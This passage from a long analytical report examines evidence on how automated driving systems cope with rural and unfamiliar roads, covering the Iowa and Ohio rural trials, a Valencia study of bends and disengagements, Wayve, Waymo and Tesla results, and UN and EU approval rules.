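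*TerraZero* (2026) reports much better transfer. Its model learned entirely by practising with copies of itself in simulation. A version that had practised only on US maps scored 0.747 for realistic driving in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a version whose practice included Singapore. The paper concludes that the model had learned to follow the lanes in front of it, not to keep to the right. Wang and colleagues' model did much worse at first, possibly because it had copied people who always kept right, so how a system learns may matter as much as where it learns.

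Developers could also use this kind of practice to cover some of the situations missing from a highway record, for example by having copies of a model meet thousands of times on a simulated single-track lane. But the copies would learn to negotiate with one another, and a farmer with a trailer may behave quite differently. Both simulators also supplied the road layout, which a car on an unmapped lane has to infer.

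Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, show how a planner can behave when the road layout is new. They trained it on two university campuses and a suburb in Japan, plus a controlled test site, with a specialised version for each. On three unfamiliar maps, they measured how far each planned path moved sideways from the line of its starting lane over eight seconds. The average was 4.5 m on a research campus and 4.8 m in a suburb, but 31.9 m in an open park, which lacked the paired opposite-direction lanes found at all the training sites. Correct paths can also move sideways, for example around a bend, but 31.9 m is far more than the planner produced elsewhere.

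Choosing the best of the four versions for every scene would have improved the average by only 0.9 m. Like reweighting, this could only use what the planner had already learned. New training helped much more. Bending and rotating the lanes in the original scenes, combined with a different specialised version, cut the park figure to 11.1 m. In a separate comparison, adding just 20 scenes from the unfamiliar suburb cut the average across all three maps from 12.4 m to 6.9 m.

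These gains were in planned paths rather than completed drives. When Li and colleagues adapted a planner to other cities, its paths moved sideways less, but it drove worse in simulation. Two other methods had low figures partly because their planned paths kept the car almost still.

### The case for general driving skill

Most of these models learned from one city or a few small sites. Supporters of general-purpose driving models can fairly reply that any given road would differ much less from the training data if a network were trained on many countries, road types and weather conditions. The theorem supports this, because varied training can reduce the difference between old roads and new ones. Many of these networks are end-to-end, meaning they turn sensor data into a driving path without separate hand-written rules for each kind of road.

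Wayve, a London company, runs its cars without detailed maps. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, training the model on both British and American recordings lowered its prediction errors in every region, including Germany, where it had not trained.

In 2025 Wayve took a single model on a tour without retraining it for each place. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the first 90 cities and more than 10,000 hours of driving, half of it in dense urban areas. Wayve had no earlier data from 14 percent of those cities. The cars also drove on Alpine hairpins and tractor trails in rural Italy. The tour eventually passed 500 cities, according to Tech.eu's *Wayve raises $1.2B at $8.6B valuation to scale embodied AI* (2026). Business Chief's *What Wayve’s $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders* reports that Wayve had no data from 219 of them.

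This is substantial evidence that one model can cope with many unfamiliar places under supervision. But Wayve ran the test itself, and its written account leaves out how many times supervisors took over and how far the model drove on rural roads. The model could have completed the tour whether it needed help every ten minutes or every ten hours.

Wayve's other results suggest that local data still helps considerably. Its model did worse in the US than in Britain at first, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, EV Magazine reports. After 500 hours it was approaching its British performance in city and highway driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. In Japan the model drove on the first day, and a month of local data doubled its performance on Wayve's internal measure, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025).

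A large company can easily collect a few hundred hours of driving, so the need for local training data is a weak objection to expanding onto rural roads. Showing that the car is safe there takes much more driving. At 30 mph, 500 hours is 15,000 miles. By the rule of three, a car with no collisions over that distance could still have a true rate as high as 200 collisions per million miles, about 200 times the rate of major collisions for manually driven Teslas on local roads.

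Tesla's evidence for general skill comes from a much larger fleet, again with a human supervising. In Tesla's North American figures, FSD had fewer major collisions than manual driving on every class of road. It also passed most of Tesla's tests on European routes that the company says were not used in training. FSD is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

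In a small independent test, ADAC, the German motoring club, used the system for about two hours in and around Copenhagen, with the testers' hands ready at the wheel. *Vertrauensfrage 🚗 Tesla FSD meistert viel* (Schock, 2026) reports that the system coped confidently with a narrow country road and oncoming traffic but broke traffic rules four times. This is direct evidence that the system can handle such a road, but not that it does so reliably. Even if it had handled ten oncoming cars there without error, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in four. Tesla may also have had Danish recordings to train on, so the roads were not necessarily new to the system.

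Waymo's evidence comes from expanding its driverless service to new cities. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras need support from other kinds of sensors. A laser scanner could help on unlit country roads because it supplies its own light, so its view changes little after dark.

In July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that the company would remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Waymo (2026) announced that by mid-October anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could hail a driverless car. Opening several cities within a year suggests that much of what Waymo's cars learned in the first cities carries over to new ones.

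Waymo prepares for each new city, however. According to Waymo (2026), local drivers covered tens of thousands of miles in London, and it used that driving to train its system in a simulated version of the city. Its cars began driving themselves there in April, with specialists behind the wheel. Even with this kind of preparation, Waymo's cars in 15 US cities keep meeting situations they can't handle, as The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes.

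The company's hardest test of whether driving skill carries over between types of road has been the move from city streets to freeways. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) asks why the roads that were supposed to be easiest for self-driving cars now seem hardest. An excellent record in cities and millions of supervised freeway miles did not prevent the construction-zone failures described earlier.

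## What tests on different roads have measured

To compare types of road directly, researchers need to drive the same vehicle on several of them. Such trials are uncommon, and Carney, Johnson Kaiser and Ahmad (2023) write that most testing and development of automated vehicles has taken place in developed areas. One exception is their own project, ADS for Rural America, in which University of Iowa researchers drove one van 80 times around a loop of highway, farm roads and small towns between November 2021 and May 2023.

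### One Iowa loop in six phases

The US Department of Transportation funded the $7 million project, according to the University of Iowa. The vehicle was a Ford Transit shuttle van running Apollo, an open-source driving program. It followed a detailed map and could determine its position on the road to within about four inches, The Gazette reports. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a co-pilot watched the software and recorded the reason for each takeover. Most of the passengers were volunteers over 65.

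The 48-mile loop runs through Iowa City and the towns of Hills, Riverside and Kalona. Its highway section is on US 218. Highways 1, 6 and 22, also on the loop, are mostly ordinary roads with junctions, despite their names. Each phase added a kind of road or a task, but the van drove the whole loop every time, so the percentages below cover all the roads, not just the new ones.

| Phase | What it added | Share of each full loop automated | Reasons drivers took over |
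|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Nov 2021 | Divided highway | A large part | Lower speed limits the van did not recognise |
| 2, Feb–Mar 2022 | Two-lane roads and ramps | 27–75% | Turns, traffic lights, speed limits |
| 3, June–July 2022 | Towns | 89–95% | Turns, parking, railway crossings |
| 4, Oct 2022 | Gravel and unmarked roads | 96–99% | Parking, turns, railway crossings |
| 5, Jan 2023 | Warnings from other vehicles | 94–99.5% | Turns onto a fast road, lost mobile connection |
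| 6, Apr–May 2023 | Parking areas | 96–100% | Turns, lane changes, parked vehicles |

In Phase 1 the software could not exceed 50 mph, so the driver switched on the hazard lights on the highway. The van still drove a large part of the loop itself because so much of it was highway. Carney reports in *Phase 2 (Two Lane Undivided Highway and On- and Off-ramps) Evaluation Report* that the van had trouble merging and that drivers took over 31 times because it did not slow down for a lower speed limit. Engineers then corrected the speed limits on the map, and takeovers for this reason fell to 15 in Phase 2.

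Differences between the roads explain little of the wide range in Phase 2. On six trips, the software lost its planned path in Kalona, where parts of the route overlapped on the map, and the driver had to drive most of Highway 1 manually. The percentages alone could therefore give the false impression that Highway 1 was too hard for the van.

### What the automated share leaves out

Automation covered 59 percent of the recorded miles in Phase 2 and 99 percent in Phase 6, but the distance between takeovers grew much less. Drivers chose to take over 171 times in Phase 2, or about once every 2.9 automated miles. In Phase 3 they did so 283 times, according to Carney's *Phase 3 (Urban Driving) Evaluation Report*, or once every two to two and a half miles, depending on whether the count includes three trips with missing data. In Phase 6 there were 259 takeovers, or about one every 3.7 miles. The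 van's routes got harder throughout, so even a steady rate represents progress, though far less than the rise from 59 to 99 percent suggests.

Humans drove only 12 of the 962 miles recorded in Phase 6. They took over 259 times, for an average of about 75 metres each time. The average loop had 13 takeovers.

One night trip in Phase 6 has a recorded share of 100 percent, which cannot be exactly right. The software could not reverse, so the driver always had to back out of an angled parking space in Hills by hand (Carney, 2024, *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report*). The mileage record evidently omits manoeuvres that short.

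### Gravel was easier than turning onto a fast road

The van drove itself for 99 percent of the gravel miles in Phase 4 and 99 percent of the miles on a paved road with no markings. It did not need painted lines because it followed the map. Local drivers keep near the middle of a gravel road to avoid the loose edges, so the engineers moved the van's path on the map about 18 inches to the left. On the unmarked paved road, they added virtual speed limits before the bends and a blind hill, where the posted 45 mph was too fast.

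Meeting other vehicles was a much smaller part of the test, since the van met only two on the gravel in ten trips. It passed a large truck successfully, but the driver took over when it met a pickup in glare on an S-bend on a hill. Two attempts are too few to give a useful estimate of the success rate. The van could in principle move aside for an obstacle, but Carney (2024) writes in *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report* that the laser scanners did not detect obstacles far enough ahead to give it much time to do so.

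After the ride, 80 percent of the 20 volunteers in Phase 4 nevertheless said they would trust a highly automated vehicle on gravel, up from 45 percent before it. Most of them had seen the van follow an empty gravel road, which is only the easier part of the task.

The van had more trouble at junctions with fast roads than on gravel. The table shows how often it completed each of five manoeuvres without a takeover in Phase 6.

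| Manoeuvre | Completed |
|---|---|
| Straight on along Highway 1 at a four-way stop | 20 of 20 |
| Left from the gravel road onto the unmarked paved road | 19 of 20 |
| Right from the unmarked paved road onto Highway 1 | 13 of 20 |
| Right onto Highway 6 at a yield sign | 10 of 20 |
| Left onto Highway 22 at a stop sign | 10 of 20 |

Traffic on the last three roads travels at about 55 mph, and the laser scanners did not always detect an approaching vehicle early enough for the van to finish the turn. When going straight at traffic lights, the van succeeded at least 18 times out of 20 at every junction. The gap between 20 and 10 successes is too large for chance to explain, and it arose in the same van on the same days. An engineer deciding where such a van could operate would learn more from this table than from the share of miles automated, which was over 90 percent on every class of road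 except parking lots.

Tests on the loop also produced a rare count of rural hazards. In Phase 6 the van met 38 horse-drawn buggies, or one every 25 miles, and 32 pieces of farm machinery. Kalona has a large Amish community, so buggies would be much less common in most of the country. The van was driving itself at the start of 253 encounters with buggies, pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, and drivers took over in 16 of them.

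### Failures that a driver caught

Some of the van's faults could have caused a crash if no one had been at the wheel. On the last trip of Phase 2, its satellite positioning unit restarted and stopped sending data. The van gave no warning, failed to follow a curve and began to leave the road. The driver could switch automation back on even though the software that detected obstacles and planned the path was no longer working. The team later added an alarm.

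On another trip, freezing rain covered the front of the roof-mounted laser scanner. The software treated the blocked area as empty space, so it stopped showing oncoming vehicles that the people on board could see. In Phase 6, satellite corrections deteriorated and the van drifted right until it hit the rumble strip. This happened on a rural main road on a clear night, although open country suited satellite positioning in the Minnesota experiments described earlier. A replacement modem on a different mobile network arrived soon afterwards.

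Mobile coverage also mattered in Phase 5, when another car imitated a stopped school bus and sent its position to the van over the internet. The van stopped as intended in all seven encounters. In two of them the connection then dropped, so the van stayed stopped after the "bus" had left and the driver had to take over. The team had deliberately tested at the edge of coverage, according to Carney's *Phase 5 (Connected Vehicles) Evaluation Report*. At the start of Phase 6, the van failed to stop for the same "bus" because engineers had accidentally overwritten the code for it.

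Omar Ahmad, the institute's deputy director, said the van safely negotiated 99 percent of the route. He also concluded that automated vehicles needed more work before they could handle Iowa's rural roads safely, according to KIWA Radio's *UI research finds automated vehicles not yet ready for rural roads*. Both statements fit the data. Engineers had two years to adjust the map and software to one loop, so the results show what preparation can achieve on known rural roads. They don't show how the van would have done on another gravel road, which the team would have had to map before testing the van there.

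Ohio ran a similar project with a larger budget of $13.4 million. The *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) covers tests on three routes near Athens, in the south-east of the state. The vehicles also used Apollo. According to TRC, a vehicle-testing organisation that worked on the project, passenger vehicles made 331 trips and drove more than 5,000 miles, nearly 3,000 of them automated. The system disengaged on about three-quarters of the trips.

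If those disengagements were scattered at random, there would have been about 1.4 per trip, or one every 6.5 automated miles. It seems more likely that they came in clusters, in which case there were more. Comparing Ohio's automated share of about 60 percent with Iowa's 99 percent doesn't show which vehicle was better, because the Ohio team had to prepare several routes while the Iowa team could keep improving on one.

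### Bends and disengagements near Valencia

In *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads*, López, Moll and colleagues tested ordinary cars without the detailed map that the Iowa research van had. They used a 2018 Audi Q2 and a 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan, both with supervised systems that keep the car in the centre of the lane and adjust its speed to the car ahead. One experienced driver took both cars along three rural roads in Valencia province, Spain, in July 2023 and February 2024. The paper gives the length as 159 km, but its road segments add up to about 79 km, so the larger figure seems to count both directions.

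Cameras recorded the system's status and the car's position, which showed where automation was on. The team counted only disengagements that the system itself initiated, and left out those that poor markings might have caused. Before the drives, they had divided the roads into 33 segments, each about equally winding along its length, using this measure:

curvature change rate = total angle of all the bends ÷ length of the segment

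The unit is gons per kilometre, and a full circle has 400 gons. On the straightest segment the rate was zero. The most winding one turned through 950 gons in 1.7 km, more than two full circles. The model's estimates fall steeply as the road becomes more winding:

| Curvature change rate | Share of distance with automation on |
|---|---|
| Under 100 gon/km | Over 90% |
| 100–250 gon/km | 60–90% |
| Over 250 gon/km | Under 50% |
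| Over 400 gon/km | Under 25% |

The main part of the model is an equation for the odds that the system is on. With the other features of the road held at their averages, it is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 1.41 − 1.17z

On a segment with an average curvature change rate, automation is expected to be on for 80 percent of the distance. That share falls to 56 percent when the rate is one standard deviation above average, and to 28 percent when it is two above. Separate terms in the model cover segments where the system stayed on or off the whole way. The radius of the curves, the length of the straights and the shape of crests and dips had weaker estimated effects, any of which could be zero.

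The model accounts for 83 percent of the variation in the data, but it might do worse on new roads. Each segment contributed up to four measurements, from two cars in two directions, and the team checked the model's predictions by splitting these measurements at random. A prediction for the Audi on a given segment could therefore draw on the Tiguan's result from the same bends. Holding back whole segments, or a whole road, would have been a harder test.

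The cause of the disengagements is also less clear than the pattern. These systems worked only at 65 km/h or above. On one segment the average curve had a radius of 63 m. Taking such a curve at 65 km/h pushes the occupants sideways with more than half the force of gravity, so most drivers would slow down. Some disengagements may therefore have happened because the car dropped below the minimum speed the manufacturer chose, and a system without a minimum might do better on the same curves.

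López and colleagues consider the middle range, from 100 to 250 gon/km, the most dangerous, because automation works often enough there for drivers to trust it. That is plausible, and the Tesla drivers who hit the metal debris near San Diego were in a similar position. But the study did not measure drivers' reactions or crash rates. It did show that, in daylight on rural roads in good condition, two common cars kept automation on almost everywhere the road curved gently and lost it over most of the distance where the road was very winding.

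### British trials and car-magazine tests

Nissan's 21-month evolvAD project tested automated cars on British residential streets and country roads. *Self-driving vehicles face 'unique challenges'* (Visavadia, 2025) reports that the hardest places were narrow streets with a single usable lane and winding rural roads without markings. For the rural roads, Nissan added a chassis control system that improved the car's braking and steering. On residential streets, it used existing CCTV cameras to give the car a view beyond its own sensors. Few country lanes have cameras, so this use of CCTV would not transfer easily to them.

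Nissan says its cars drove more than 16,000 autonomous miles without an accident over eight years, in evolvAD and two earlier projects. The total combines miles on motorways, city centres, residential streets and countryside roads, so it doesn't show the accident rate on any one type of road. It is also small enough that, by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 190 accidents per million miles. At the British casualty rates given earlier, nearly any driver would be expected to drive 16,000 miles without hurting anyone.

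Magazine tests are independent and give several cars the same task, but they are very short. In November 2026, for McNamara's *Hands-free assisted driving megatest*, Auto Express sent seven cars with driver assistance around a 37-mile British route that included motorway and a variety of other roads. Because all seven cars drove the same mix of roads, comparing them is much fairer than comparing manufacturers' own figures, although traffic still varies from one run to the next.

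However, one lap is weak evidence of reliability. Even a car that completed all 37 miles without help could, by the rule of three, need help as often as every 12 miles. If only a few of those miles were on country lanes, the evidence for lanes alone would be even weaker. ADAC's two hours around Copenhagen have the same limitation. A single failure is more informative than a single success because it proves the system can fail in that situation.

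A mixed route is still better evidence for this purpose than a highway test. Edmunds, the American car-buying site, compared the leading hands-free systems on Interstate 405 in Los Angeles and described the results as "impressive, terrifying and occasionally straight-up bewildering". Such a test suits systems that buyers will use mainly on freeways, but it can't show which would best handle a hedge-lined bend, where the ranking might be different.

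### Why disengagement counts are weak evidence

Developers and journalists often rank self-driving systems by miles per disengagement, but a company can raise that number by choosing where to drive. Suppose a car disengages once every 100 miles on city streets and once every 10,000 on freeways. After 10,000 street miles, it has 100 disengagements. If the company then adds 90,000 freeway miles, the car has 109 disengagements in 100,000 miles, or one every 917 miles, which is about nine times the original figure even though the car hasn't improved. Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor who studies automated driving, has made the same objection about companies collecting easy freeway miles.

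California's reports don't solve this problem. The state has required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements every year. Companies list the kind of place where each one happened, such as a freeway, street or rural road, but they give their mileage only by vehicle and month. Nobody can therefore work out a disengagement rate for each kind of road. A company with 90 disengagements on streets and ten on freeways may have driven nine times as many miles on streets as on freeways.

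Percentages of disengagements by cause have the same weakness. López and colleagues, citing California's 2020 report, say that road infrastructure caused 64 percent of disengagements, especially on bends. That could mean bends are hard, or that the test cars had few other problems. The figure also depends on who decided what counted as a cause.

Definitions of a disengagement vary even more than routes do. California asked for cases where the technology failed or where safe driving required the human to take over immediately. The Valencia team counted only cases where the system switched itself off, while the Iowa co-pilots recorded every takeover. In Phase 6, the Iowa van drove 950 automated miles with 259 disengagements by the Iowa team's count but none by the Valencia definition.

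Many of those takeovers were not failures in any ordinary sense. In Phase 3, the team had decided in advance that humans would park the van and drive it through parking lots, over railway crossings and along the gravel road. These four tasks account for 91 of the 283 takeovers. Sometimes the van waited at a red light where it could legally have turned right, and the driver took over so that the cars behind would not have to wait. In the total, a takeover made as a courtesy counts the same as one that prevents a collision.

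Results also depend on how cautious the safety driver is. The Iowa van completed the left turn onto Highway 22 four times out of ten in Phase 4, zero out of ten in Phase 5, and ten out of 20 in Phase 6. Carney writes that in Phase 5 the driver did not feel comfortable letting the van handle the junction, so that result reflects the driver's caution as well as the van's ability. In Phase 2, one of the three safety drivers recorded 12.9 automated miles on the main roads, while the others recorded 16.9 and 16.1. The lower figure rests on only two trips, because the comparison leaves out trips on which the automation failed, but that driver also reported feeling less comfortable with the system.

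A cautious supervisor takes over more often, which keeps everyone safer but makes the system look worse. If a company rewards low takeover counts, its drivers have a reason to wait longer before stepping in, which could improve the figure while making the test more dangerous. One remedy is to replay each takeover in a simulator and estimate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. The estimate depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves, but it at least separates near-collisions from takeovers made out of courtesy to other road users.

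Disengagements are more useful when the vehicle, route, drivers and definition of a disengagement stay the same. The Iowa records show that the van had persistent trouble with turns onto fast roads, and an engineer could work on that without knowing how the van compares with other self-driving vehicles.

### Which comparisons are fair

Carney's reports break down automated miles by class of road but takeovers by cause, so they can't be used to compare takeover rates on highways and gravel roads. Tesla's fleet data, discussed earlier, compare collision rates on highways and other roads but have no separate category for rural roads. The table sorts the comparisons that the trials do allow.

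| Comparison | Result | Is it fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, Phase 6: straight on along Highway 1 at a four-way stop, or left onto Highway 22 | 20 of 20 or 10 of 20 completed | Yes. Same van, same trips |
| Valencia: gentle or very winding rural roads | Automation on for over 90% or under 25% of the distance | Yes, for these two cars in good conditions |
| Iowa, Phase 4: gravel or unmarked paved road | 99% of miles automated on both | Partly. The van met only two oncoming vehicles on the gravel |
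| Iowa: whole loop in Phase 2 or Phase 6 | 59% or 99% of miles automated | Only as a measure of progress on that loop |
| Iowa, Phase 6, or Ohio | 99% or about 60% of miles automated | No. Different routes and amounts of preparation |
| Iowa, Phase 6, or Valencia: disengagements | 259 takeovers, or system-initiated disengagements only | No. Different definitions |
| Nissan: motorway or countryside | No accidents in 16,000 miles on all roads together | No. The total has no breakdown by road |

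## How regulators and testers match evidence to roads

A regulator can match an approval to its evidence by permitting a system only on the kinds of road where its developer has tested it. International rules already do this for cars that drive themselves on motorways. They allow supervised systems on many more roads because a human driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Europe's dispute over Tesla's system is largely about how much regulators can rely on the driver to do that.

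### What the UN rules require

Many countries, including all EU members, base vehicle approvals on regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, as RDW explains.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching the road, though the driver must stay available to take over. According to the text on MarkLines, a car-industry information service, the regulation restricts these systems to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The original version also capped the speed at 60 km/h, which made the systems useful mainly in motorway traffic jams.

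Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the speed cap to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The permitted roads stayed the same, but the task became much harder. With a half-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 31 m to stop from 60 km/h and 127 m from 130 km/h.

A later supplement, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle". Two motorways that look identical can therefore need different evidence if traffic approaches faster on one of them, as it can on German Autobahns without a speed limit. Suppose a car at 130 km/h moves into the path of one doing 200 km/h, whose driver takes a second to react and then brakes gently at 3 m/s². The gap must be at least 82 m, or nearly 220 m if the approaching car is doing 250 km/h.

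Regulation 171 covers supervised systems, which face much weaker requirements than automated driving systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, an automated driving system must manage every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain (ODD) without further input from the driver. A supervised system instead has "system operational boundaries" and may fail to recognise some conditions even within them, so the driver must handle what it misses. Approval under Regulation 171 is therefore no evidence that a system could drive unaided on the roads where drivers may use it.

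In June 2026 the UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems on any kind of road. They consist of a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a matching global technical regulation for countries with other arrangements, such as the United States. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Its manufacturer must also have an audited process for managing safety and keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

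The rules contain no single numerical threshold for performance. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, outlines an approach built on the safety case, in which the manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD) and has to justify the system's safety within it. A company could include single-track lanes in its ODD, but it would then have to explain how the car copes with an oncoming tractor.

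This approach has an advantage over a fixed list of tests, which might suit city taxis but miss the hazards particular to farm roads. But it depends heavily on whether the assessor notices that a hazard has been left out. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

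Assessors can still run their own tests. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would let them choose situations inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. Tests beyond the ODD are especially useful for a motorway system. An assessor could check that the system does not activate on a two-lane road, or that it reacts safely when roadworks put opposing traffic on the same side of the barrier.

The new UN regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, later than the month or so after adoption that UN News expected. Objections from more than a fifth of the participating countries would block it.

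### A permit for 100 km of motorway

National authorities can give much narrower permission for testing. In July 2026 the Belgian start-up Aidoptation announced a permit to test a Level 4 car at 120 km/h on 100 km of the E313 and E314 motorways in the province of Limburg. *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test* (Popa, 2026) describes the permit as the first of its kind in the European Union. The company grew out of a driverless racing series, and its test car makes driving decisions without AI.

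At 120 km/h the car could cover the whole permitted distance in 50 minutes. The network is small enough for engineers to inspect every ramp and bridge and drive it hundreds of times. A good record there would be strong evidence about those two motorways and reasonable evidence about similar ones nearby. Because the permit names the roads it covers, it gives no grounds for a broader conclusion.

The permit covers testing but not sale. A carmaker would struggle to sell a car that drove itself only in Limburg, so commercial approvals have to cover classes of road, and someone has to decide how broad those classes should be.

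### Tesla's request to the European Union

Tesla's supervised system does not comply with Regulation 171. Tesla argues that a neural network trained on human driving is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations", and that the regulation prevents some safe manoeuvres. The company therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which lets a national authority provisionally approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe.

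A provisional approval applies only in the EU member state that grants it. Other member states can accept it for their own roads, and a vote of all 27 member states decides whether it becomes valid across the EU.

Two of Tesla's five exemption requests seek the same permission, one for highways and the other for all other roads. Tesla wants the car to start manoeuvres by itself and to stop prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided it detects that they are paying attention. Separating the requests was sensible because it lets an authority judge the evidence for each.

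For highways, Tesla cites 99 percent fewer minor collisions during lane changes than in manual driving, and 67 percent fewer signs of driver fatigue. For other roads, it cites 95 percent fewer minor collisions across 214 million lane changes, along with its North American collision rates and its tests on fixed routes in European cities.

This evidence applies better to city streets than to country roads. On a road with one lane each way, the only other lane carries oncoming traffic, so lane-change results from wider roads are of little use. Tesla wants to allow hands-off driving on non-highway roads too, but it lists no fatigue study for them. A European demonstration video includes rural roads and shows no interventions, but Tesla chose the clips.

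RDW gave provisional approval in April 2026 after examining the system for more than 18 months. It reports over 1,000 test runs of its own and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including "a broad variety of road types". It has not published results for each road type, and says manufacturers' commercial secrets limit what it can release.

RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system. That distance is too short to show an improvement over manual driving, even with a clean record. Tesla's North American record covers a much greater distance, but RDW warns that the American and European software versions are not comparable. The decision must therefore have rested largely on RDW's own tests, near misses and the monitoring of drivers.

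An approval limited to motorways was possible. RDW points out that BMW and Ford have approvals for hands-off driving on motorways, and Ford also got its approval through Article 39.

### National approvals and the December vote

Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted the Dutch approval by mid-June, and about a dozen countries, most of them small, had approved the system by early December. Each decision builds on RDW's work, so they are not independent assessments, though some governments added tests.

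Belgium tested Tesla's FSD over 5,000 km before deciding whether to allow it. According to EVwire, the test was meant to cover features that differ from those on Dutch roads, including trams, bicycle streets, signs for built-up areas and temporary signals at roadworks. In a letter reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Belgium approves Tesla FSD*, the Flemish mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, wrote that the system mostly drove defensively and cautiously. Her officials had also raised concerns about how well it suited Belgian traffic. She accepted the approval and asked them to keep talking to Tesla and RDW about those concerns and about a phased introduction.

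The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent road-safety body in Brussels, objected to the process from the start. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned in April that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one national approval. Belgium's tests weaken the complaint about relying on a single country, but the complaint about secrecy still applies, since outsiders can't check how the system did on rural roads if RDW doesn't publish the results.

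France was among the most vocal critics, mainly over speed and driver monitoring. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers and cut the amount by which they can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent. On 4 December the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). His ministry has asked for closer monitoring of the system on French roads.

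The countries had not voted as of 5 December 2026. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee had discussed the system at two earlier meetings and that its next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so a large country's support matters a lot. If the countries reject the request, the existing national approvals become invalid.

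### Speeding in Belgian 30 km/h zones

In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested the system over three days and about 400 km. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car broke the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. It also tried to overtake cyclists on bicycle streets, where this is illegal. Belgium's own test was supposed to cover these streets.

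The difference between 30 and 44 km/h matters on a street with children. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h can just stop for a child 10 m ahead. At 44 km/h, it would hit the child at about 36 km/h.

The car's screen often showed that it had recognised a 30 km/h sign while giving the limit as 50. This undermines the main argument for approving the system, that an attentive driver will correct its mistakes, because a driver who missed the sign and trusted the displayed limit would see nothing to correct. Tesla's new cap of 10 percent over the limit would not solve this problem. The cap is 33 km/h when the car uses the correct limit of 30, but 55 when it uses 50.

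The test was small, and the group that ran it campaigns on the issue. It did not compare the car with human drivers, many of whom also speed in 30 km/h zones. Johanna.be did report that the car was cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them, which makes its criticisms more credible. The car also repeatedly misread the same limit, which looks more like a systematic fault than bad luck.

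Tesla did not respond to requests for comment from Reuters, which reported the story. Earlier in September, Tesla had published a study arguing that cars using the system keep pace with surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively. The company makes a similar case in its Article 39 application, using 708 European samples in which the car exceeded the limit it had detected. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median vehicle nearby.

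Keeping pace with traffic is a reasonable defence for speeding on a busy motorway, where a much slower car can be a hazard. The defence is weak in a 30 km/h zone, where the limit is meant to protect people outside the cars, and it does not apply on an empty street with no traffic to match. RDW said it would consider the Belgian report. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible".

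An average can hide a fault like this. Suppose 30 km/h zones make up 5 percent of the distance a car drives, and it speeds for 80 percent of that distance but only 2 percent of the rest. It still keeps to the limit for about 94 percent of its total distance. Collision counts can hide the fault too, because most speeding doesn't end in a crash. Belgium had the most favourable collision figures of the countries in Tesla's August data.

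Tests of individual skills can also miss problems with related tasks. Tesla reports a 99.9 percent pass rate for giving way to cyclists in European cities, and Johanna.be's observations are consistent with that. But giving way to a cyclist who crosses the car's path is a different task from staying behind one on a street where overtaking is banned.

### Euro NCAP's highway and interurban grades

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing organisation, grades driver assistance separately from its star ratings. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) extends the grading beyond highways to interurban roads, which connect towns. The protocol's collision scenarios include an adult pedestrian and a cyclist, each moving along the road in the same direction as the car and in line with its edge. Both are common on country roads without a pavement, though neither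 should be on a motorway.

The score has two halves of 100 points each. Safety backup covers what the car does if the system fails, the driver falls asleep or becomes unresponsive, or a collision is imminent. Assistance competence combines a score for how well the car helps with speed, distance and steering with another for how well it keeps the driver involved. Only the lower of those two scores counts:

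total = smaller of (vehicle assistance, driver engagement) + safety backup

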